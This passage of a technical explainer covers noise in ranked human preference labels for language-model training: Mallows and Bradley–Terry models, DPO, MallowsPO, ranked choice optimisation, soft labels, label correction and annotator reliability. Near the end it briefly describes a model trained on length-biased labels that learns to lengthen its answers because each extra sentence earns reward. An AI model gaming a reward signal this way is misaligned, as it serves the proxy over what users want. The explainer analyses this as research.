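If all items have the same distribution of errors, the hardest pair in a random utility model is an adjacent one, because two items further apart differ more in utility than any adjacent pair between them. As in the Mallows model, an adjacent pair then determines how many rankings are needed to recover the exact order. Here it is the pair closest in utility, and the other adjacent pairs may be easy. An estimate of the number of rankings needed that uses one average φ will be too high for the easy pairs and much too low for the closest one.

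Unequal variances can break even this rule. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with error standard deviations of 0.3 for x and y and 3 for z. Judges put x above its neighbour y 88 per cent of the time, but above z, two places lower, only 63 per cent. An item as divisive as z is hard to order against every other item on the list, not just its neighbours.

An analyst can check for both problems by calculating the share of judges who agree with the estimated order of each pair. Under the Mallows model, pairs with the same gap should have the same share, apart from random variation. With 5,000 rankings, the standard error of a share is at most 0.7 percentage points, so shares of 69 and 55 per cent for two adjacent pairs of sushi rule out a single φ. With 25 rankings, the standard error is about 10 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Small studies can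 therefore fail to detect that the noise model is wrong, although they depend on it most for estimating how reliable their results are.

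## Training language models on ranked feedback

Developers who train a language model on people's rankings usually have thousands of prompts, each with a few answers and a single ranking or comparison. One ranking or comparison is far too little to recover the exact order of the answers to any one prompt. But developers want a model that gives better answers in general, and they can combine evidence from many prompts to train it.

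### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, the developer trains a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. If people preferred answer w and rejected answer l, training reduces the loss

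−ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The second stage of RLHF has a known solution: the best model gives an answer y a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ), where π₀ is the starting model's probability and τ is the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write β for τ.) Solving for r gives τ × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in a comparison. The difference in reward is therefore

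s = τ × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))]

and DPO trains the language model directly on the loss −ln σ(s).

The size of each DPO update is proportional to 1 − σ(s), so labels that contradict the model's current preference produce the largest updates. If the model already favours the better answer with s = 2, a correct label has a factor of 0.12 and a reversed one has a factor of 0.88, about seven times as large.

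### Six labels from four answers

Both methods learn from pairs, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 of them. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, converted each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six labels. If annotators follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, the gap formula gives these error rates:

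| Gap | Pairs | Chance of a wrong label | Expected wrong labels | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.238 | 0.48 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.162 | 0.16 | 10% |

On average 1.64 of the six labels are wrong, or 27 per cent. Only one ranking in five gives six correct labels.

The developer doesn't know how far apart two answers are in the true order, but the same error rates apply to gaps in the annotator's ranking, because exchanging the roles of items and positions leaves the number of reversals unchanged. Two answers that the annotator placed next to each other are therefore also in the wrong order one time in three. The annotator's first and last answers are in the wrong order 16 per cent of the time.

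The six labels from a ranking of four items depend on one another. Six yes-or-no answers can be combined in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are rankings, and the other 40 contain cycles. Mistakes also come in groups, because an annotator who wrongly puts the best answer last produces three wrong labels at once. At φ = 0.5, the variance of the number of wrong labels per ranking is 39 per cent larger than it would be for six independent labels with the same error rates. A loss that adds up all the pairs therefore overstates how much information the annotator has given. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used 30,000 pairs for its Bradley–Terry fit, although its 15,000 rankings of five models contain 150,000.

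### Learning across prompts

Wrong labels do less damage when the same kind of difference appears in many prompts. Suppose that in each of 900 prompts, two answers are adjacent in the true order, and the better one cites a source while the other does not. At φ = 0.5, about 600 labels rank the answer with the source higher and 300 rank it lower. Chance typically shifts these counts by only about 14, so the advantage of citing a source is clear even though a third of the labels are wrong.

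Pooling prompts can only help the model learn what they have in common. If two answers differ only in one date, and nothing else in the data bears on that date, the model has one label to learn from. That label has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, however many other prompts there are.

### MallowsPO

People agree more about some prompts than others. Chen and colleagues contrast asking for 1 + 1, which has one correct answer, with asking for the best American city to live in. Their method, MallowsPO, gives each prompt x its own dispersion φ(x) and changes the DPO loss accordingly. Its two versions measure the distance between rankings differently.

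MallowsPO-θ uses the sum of the squared differences in position between two rankings. Its loss is

−ln σ(−2 ln φ(x) × s)

The factor −2 ln φ(x) is 1.39 at φ = 0.5 and 0.21 at φ = 0.9. At the start of training, when s is zero, a pair from a prompt with φ = 0.5 therefore has about 6.6 times as much influence as a pair from a prompt with φ = 0.9. If φ = 0.61 for every prompt, the factor is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's.

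Chen and colleagues prove that applying the factor is equivalent to multiplying the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the same amount. Prompts with high agreement therefore start with larger updates, but the model needs a smaller change in its probabilities to fit their labels.

MallowsPO-φ uses the Kendall tau distance and replaces σ with the gap formula, using s as the gap. A gap is a whole number, but s can take any value, and the formula jumps at zero. At φ = 0.5, the predicted probability rises from 0.443 to 0.557 there. Training needs a smooth function, so Chen and colleagues propose two approximations. One fits a polynomial near zero. The other replaces the gap formula with σ(−s × ln φ(x)), which agrees with it at a gap of 1. The second approximation makes MallowsPO-φ the same as MallowsPO-θ apart from a factor of two in τ, so it keeps the weight on each prompt but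 loses the particular way Mallows error rates fall with the gap.

#### Estimating a prompt's dispersion

A single comparison reveals nothing about how much people disagree, so Chen and colleagues estimate φ(x) from the language model's own uncertainty. They take the entropy H of its next-word predictions, averaged over the two answers. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next word and reaches its maximum, H_max, if all words are equally likely. The estimate is

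−ln φ(x) ≈ −c × ln(H/H_max)

where the constant c makes the average weight in the data set equal to 1. In a dialogue data set, the question of which city the Summer Palace is in received a high weight, and the question of how to get over a fear received a low one.

These examples are plausible, but a model's uncertainty can be high over how to phrase an answer that everyone would accept, or low for an answer that people disagree about. Chen and colleagues checked the estimate on rankings simulated from a Mallows model, which is a weaker test than comparing it with the disagreement among several people who answered the same prompts.

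#### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogues from Anthropic and used GPT-4 to compare the results with DPO's. On new prompts from the same data set, MallowsPO-θ won 58 per cent of comparisons at τ = 0.1 and 51 per cent at τ = 0.5, while MallowsPO-φ won 53 and 54 per cent. On two data sets of a different kind, the win rates ranged from 53 to 61 per cent.

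The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model. Its test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Adding the dispersion weight raised this rate from 42.6 to 43.1 per cent for DPO, and from 50.0 to 51.9 per cent for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison. The DPO gain is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, about 0.8 points, though MallowsPO also had the higher average over ten training runs.

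In the Llama experiment, a reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and only the best and worst went into training. This removed most comparisons between adjacent answers before the loss was applied. The weight is also the same for every pair from a prompt, so it cannot reduce the influence of close pairs relative to distant ones. The results are some evidence that weighting prompts helps, but they provide little evidence about reversals of adjacent answers. Chen and colleagues list the reason for the improvement as an open question.

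### Ranked choice preference optimisation

Tang and Feng's method, ranked choice preference optimisation, trains on the answer or top few answers an annotator ranks first, without splitting the ranking into pairs. One version uses a Mallows-type model with a different distance, the reverse major index. If the neighbours at positions i and i + 1 in an observed ranking of m items are in the wrong order, this distance increases by m − i, so a mistake near the top counts most.

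For the reference abc and φ = 0.5, the ranking bac has distance 2 and bca has distance 1. The model therefore makes a judge twice as likely to drop the best item to last place as to swap it with the second, whereas the Kendall tau distance makes the swap twice as likely. This is an odd description of human error, but the distance makes the mathematics simple. The probability that an item comes first depends only on how many of the available items are better, and any pair is in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart the two items are in the reference. In a ranking of four at φ = 0.5, two of the six pairwise labels are therefore wrong on average, and adjacent pairs supply half of the errors, compared with 61 per cent under Kendall tau.

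The loss for a pair follows from this. A label that contradicts the model's order is φ times as probable as one that agrees with it, so each contradiction costs ln(1/φ(x)). Tang and Feng estimate φ(x) by entropy, as in MallowsPO, and smooth the jump between agreement and contradiction:

loss = ln(1/φ(x)) × σ(−s)

Unlike DPO's loss, this one has an upper limit. Its updates are proportional to σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 at s = 0 and 0.10 at s = 2 or s = −2. If the model already scores two answers far apart, a reversed label on them has little effect, whereas in DPO such a label has the most. But the largest updates come from answers with nearly equal scores. Tang and Feng see these comparisons as the most informative, and they are also the ones annotators are most likely to get wrong.

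| Method | Distance | Treatment of close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | no special treatment |
| MallowsPO-θ | squared differences in position | same weight as other pairs from the prompt |
| MallowsPO-φ | Kendall tau | gap formula, which the sigmoid approximation removes |
| Mallows-type ranked choice | reverse major index | largest updates |

In Tang and Feng's main experiment, a reward model ranked answers generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

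| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Mallows-type, one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-type, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-type, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the Mallows-type loss outscored DPO by up to 13 points before length correction but by less than one point after it. Much of the advantage may therefore come from longer answers.

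DPO did clearly worse when trained on more pairs from each prompt. One possible reason is that the labels for closely ranked pairs are noisy. Another is that DPO treats the second-best answer as rejected when comparing it with the best, even though both are good. A reward model produced the labels, so human carelessness was not a direct cause.

Asking for a longer ranking did not help either. With five answers, the uncorrected win rate was 53.0 per cent when the top two were ranked, 52.6 for the top three and 51.1 for the top four. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order, which would add noise. The differences are about the size of the standard error, 1.7 points, so they don't establish that ranking only the top two is best.

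### How reliable preference labels are

One way to measure noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, where only one answer used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 of these judgements and chose the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

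If two choices are each wrong with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 59 per cent then implies an error rate of about 29 per cent, and agreement of 74 per cent implies about 15 per cent. These rates are close to the Mallows rates for gaps of 1 and 3 at φ just below 0.5. The match is only suggestive, because the study had 29 slight preferences and 46 strong ones, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, and some second answers may have been ties.

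Different people agree about as often. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students compared answers in Chinese, and their agreement approached 80 per cent, against 60 to 75 per cent in earlier work. By the same formula, 60 per cent agreement implies an error rate of 28 per cent, and 80 per cent agreement implies 11 per cent. Language models that labelled the same kind of data agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows that they are consistent but does not establish that they are accurate, because models that share a bias would also agree.

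Annotators also score similar prompts differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how often one annotator scored two similar prompts and answers at least 15 points apart. For the median annotator, this happened in more than half of the similar pairs in PRISM, a widely used data set, and in about a third of those in PluriHarms, another data set. Some of these annotators may have noticed a real difference between the two cases.

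The type of task also matters. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked the labels in common DPO data sets with a separate reward model, which quite often scored the rejected answer higher. This happened less often in a set of coding pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to see.

### Dropping close pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs that are far apart in the ranking. For four answers at φ = 0.5, the options compare as follows:

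| Training data | Labels per prompt | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one ranking | 6 | 27% |
| Pairs the annotator placed at least two apart | 3 | 21% |
| The annotator's best and worst | 1 | 16% |
| All pairs, majority of five rankings | 6 | 14% |

Keeping only the annotator's best and worst answers removes most errors because it removes most labels. In about a third of rankings, these two answers are adjacent in the true order, and their label is still wrong one time in three. Comparisons between true neighbours fall from three per prompt to about one for every three prompts, so a model trained this way has few examples from which to learn fine distinctions.

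In experiments, too, the closest pairs make poor training data on their own. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked answers at seven levels: the lowest score, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate version on each of the 21 possible pairings. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing answers two deviations above the mean with answers one deviation above it gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.6 per cent. Pairing answers two deviations above the mean with answers two deviations below it gave 48.2 per cent, about three points more than the usual best-against-worst method. No pairing left a model worse than before training.

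*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 answer pairs, with score differences of one, two, and three or more. Training on pairs with larger differences consistently produced better models. The paper attributes this to label noise, because a language model scored the answers and an occasional mistake is less likely to reverse a wide difference.

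Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rejected answer in Xiao and colleagues' close pair is one standard deviation above the mean, so it is better than about 84 per cent of the model's answers. Training on that pair makes the model less likely to write it, which would do harm even if every label were right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answer matters most, and that wide differences between the two answers help largely by raising it. The preferred answer's quality cannot explain the gap of 13.6 points between Xiao and colleagues' two pairings, because both used the same preferred answer. To separate label noise from the effect of rejecting a good answer, researchers would have to relabel the same close pairs more accurately and train again.

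He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had language models score answers from 0 to 9 and found that training worked best on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points. Prompts on which different models' answers had similar scores also made better training data than prompts with widely spread scores, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. He and colleagues conclude that the prompts with similar scores teach subtle distinctions. Choosing pairs by their score difference raised the average result over several benchmarks by 2.5 points, and choosing prompts by their score spread raised it by 1.1.

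These studies agree that the closest pairs give the worst results, but they disagree on how large the difference should be. All three used scores to choose pairs. A ranking alone does not show how far apart two answers are, since answers in neighbouring places may differ by half a point or by five.

### Keeping close pairs but trusting them less

Soft labels let a developer keep every pair. If the estimated chance of a wrong label is ε, the loss becomes

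(1 − ε) × L(w, l) + ε × L(l, w)

where L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss for preferring w to l. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists this method, under the name cDPO, among the main defences against noise. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as s grows, so training can push a doubtful pair apart without limit. The soft label has its minimum at s = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For an adjacent pair under the Mallows model this is ln(1/φ), or 0.69 at φ = 0.5.

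A debiased loss tries to recover what training on error-free labels would have given. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a technical guide from 2026, gives it as

[(1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this expression over right and wrong labels equals the loss on error-free labels, but the expression has more random variation. For an adjacent pair, the two weights are 1/(1 − φ) and φ/(1 − φ). These weights are 2 and 1 at φ = 0.5, but 10 and 9 at φ = 0.9, where the loss is a small difference between two large, noisy terms.

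Both methods normally use one error rate for the whole data set. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also describes noise with a single rate below one half. Under the Mallows model, a uniform rate of 0.27 would be too low for the adjacent pairs in a ranking of four and too high for the others. A developer could instead set ε according to how far apart two items are in the annotator's ranking, using 0.33 for neighbours, 0.24 for items two places apart and 0.16 for the first and last. This would require an estimate of φ and would still assume that every pair of neighbours is equally hard to order.

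#### Correcting labels and recognising ties

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model being trained to estimate whether each label is correct. It compares s for the pair with the recent average of s over the training data. If s is well above average, the label is probably right, and the method trains on it normally. If s is well below average, the label is probably reversed, and the method trains mostly in the opposite direction. If s is near the average, the method treats the pair partly as a tie and discourages a strong preference either way. Training begins with plain DPO because the model's early outputs provide no basis for these estimates.

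Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5 per cent. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the same data.

To find out which part of the method helps, they removed one part at a time from a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

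| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No ties | 57.6% |
| Down-weighting doubtful pairs only | 53.4% |
| No reversal of labels | 51.6% |

Reversing suspect labels helped far more than recognising ties, and more than down-weighting could. Cho and colleagues argue that filtering out reversed pairs wastes information, since a pair is still informative once it is identified as reversed.

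The method is better at finding clear mistakes than at deciding between closely matched items. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped at random, a flipped pair received a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time. Random flips also affect obvious pairs, where the model's general knowledge exposes the error, whereas Mallows errors fall mostly on neighbours, where the model has much less information to use. On a separate data set with several annotators per pair, the average tie weight rose only from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

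Annotators can also report ties themselves, but how often they do so varies widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some annotators never declared a tie and one did so for 25.7 per cent of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that annotators sometimes declare ties between items that others can tell apart.

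#### Asking more people

Of these remedies, only repeated labels add information about a particular pair. Five annotators may split 5–0 or 3–2, and training usually treats both as the same label. For an adjacent pair at φ = 0.5, the winner of a 3–2 vote has only a 67 per cent chance of being truly better, compared with the 97 per cent already calculated for a 5–0 vote. Reducing five votes to their majority discards about a third of the evidence, measured by the KL divergence.

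The technical guide suggests removing pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent of annotators agree. With five votes per pair, this removes every 3–2 split. At φ = 0.5, it removes 49 per cent of adjacent pairs and 18 per cent of pairs three places apart in the true order. The share of wrong labels among adjacent pairs falls from 21 per cent to 9 per cent.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, keep contested pairs but give them less weight. They first estimate each annotator's reliability by alternating between inferring the likely true label of every pair and calculating how often each annotator matched those labels. They then weight each pair by how much its reliable annotators agree, and discard pairs whose most likely label is a tie. They report better results than the standard methods. Their formula never gives a pair a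 weight below one half, so an even split still counts at least half as much as a unanimous vote.

Ordinary chatbot users cannot easily label the same pair repeatedly, since each asks a different question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users might prefer the stronger model's answer 70 per cent of the time, while someone who clicks at random will choose it 50 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore tell how attentive a user is from their choices over many questions, and drop the labels of careless users. This removes judges whose φ is close to 1, but it does not help an attentive user tell two similar answers apart.

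Asking one language model several times is a poor substitute for asking several people. He and colleagues found that a model trained with the average of five scores from one language model did 1.9 points worse than a model trained with a single score from the scoring model's most likely output.

### When a reversed pair does harm

Reversing two answers of nearly equal quality does little harm. In the Bradley–Terry model, a pair that differs by Δ in utility is reversed with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), so the expected loss of quality from one label is Δ/(1 + e^Δ). This is 0.05 for a difference of 0.1, rises to 0.28 for a difference of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 for a difference of 3. The expected loss is largest for pairs that differ noticeably but that annotators still get wrong about one time in five.

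Under the Mallows model, annotators are equally likely to confuse any two neighbours, however much the two differ in quality, so there is no limit on how harmful a mistake can be. Suppose an annotator ranks four medical answers, and the second is sound while the third recommends a dangerous dose. The ranking shows that the two are neighbours, but not how much they differ. If annotators confuse them a third of the time, those errors are the most worth correcting. If annotators almost never confuse them, the label is reliable, and a rule that drops neighbours discards one of the most useful comparisons in the data. Either way, the developer needs to know how large the difference is, which a score or a "much better" label can show.

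*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives only rankings of its options while their values change over time. The paper proves that the learner can fail when the rankings contain almost no noise. If the better option always ranks first, the learner can't tell a tiny advantage from a huge one. With some noise, the learner can estimate the size of the difference from how often the order reverses.

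Systematic errors do the most damage, and they are also concentrated in close pairs. With the length bias of 0.5 from the earlier example, a shorter answer that is better by 0.1 wins only 40 per cent of comparisons, while one that is better by 3 still wins 92 per cent. Pooling across prompts then hurts the developer, because the model learns to favour length as efficiently as it would learn to favour a real virtue. Training makes its answers longer because each extra sentence earns a reward.

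*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a real example of judges with a shared leaning. Automatic judges chose personalised answers considerably more often than people did. With ordinary instructions about when to use stored information, people preferred the personalised answer in 39 per cent of comparisons and the other answer in 42 per cent. When the instructions encouraged personalisation, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent. A developer who trained on the automatic labels would teach the model to personalise more than its users want.

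*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both kinds of error by flipping labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers seemed better. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose order a small change to the model would reverse. It predicted preferences more accurately than other noise-resistant methods under both kinds of error. This is encouraging, but the test had unflipped labels to compare with, which a developer with biased judges usually lacks.

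Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies two types of user who prefer different answers. In one example, raising the share of a third answer in the training data from 2 to 4 per cent reversed DPO's order of the other two, although nobody's preferences had changed. The problem remains even with unlimited data. Relabelling a pair on which users disagree until one answer wins would only hide the difference between the two groups.
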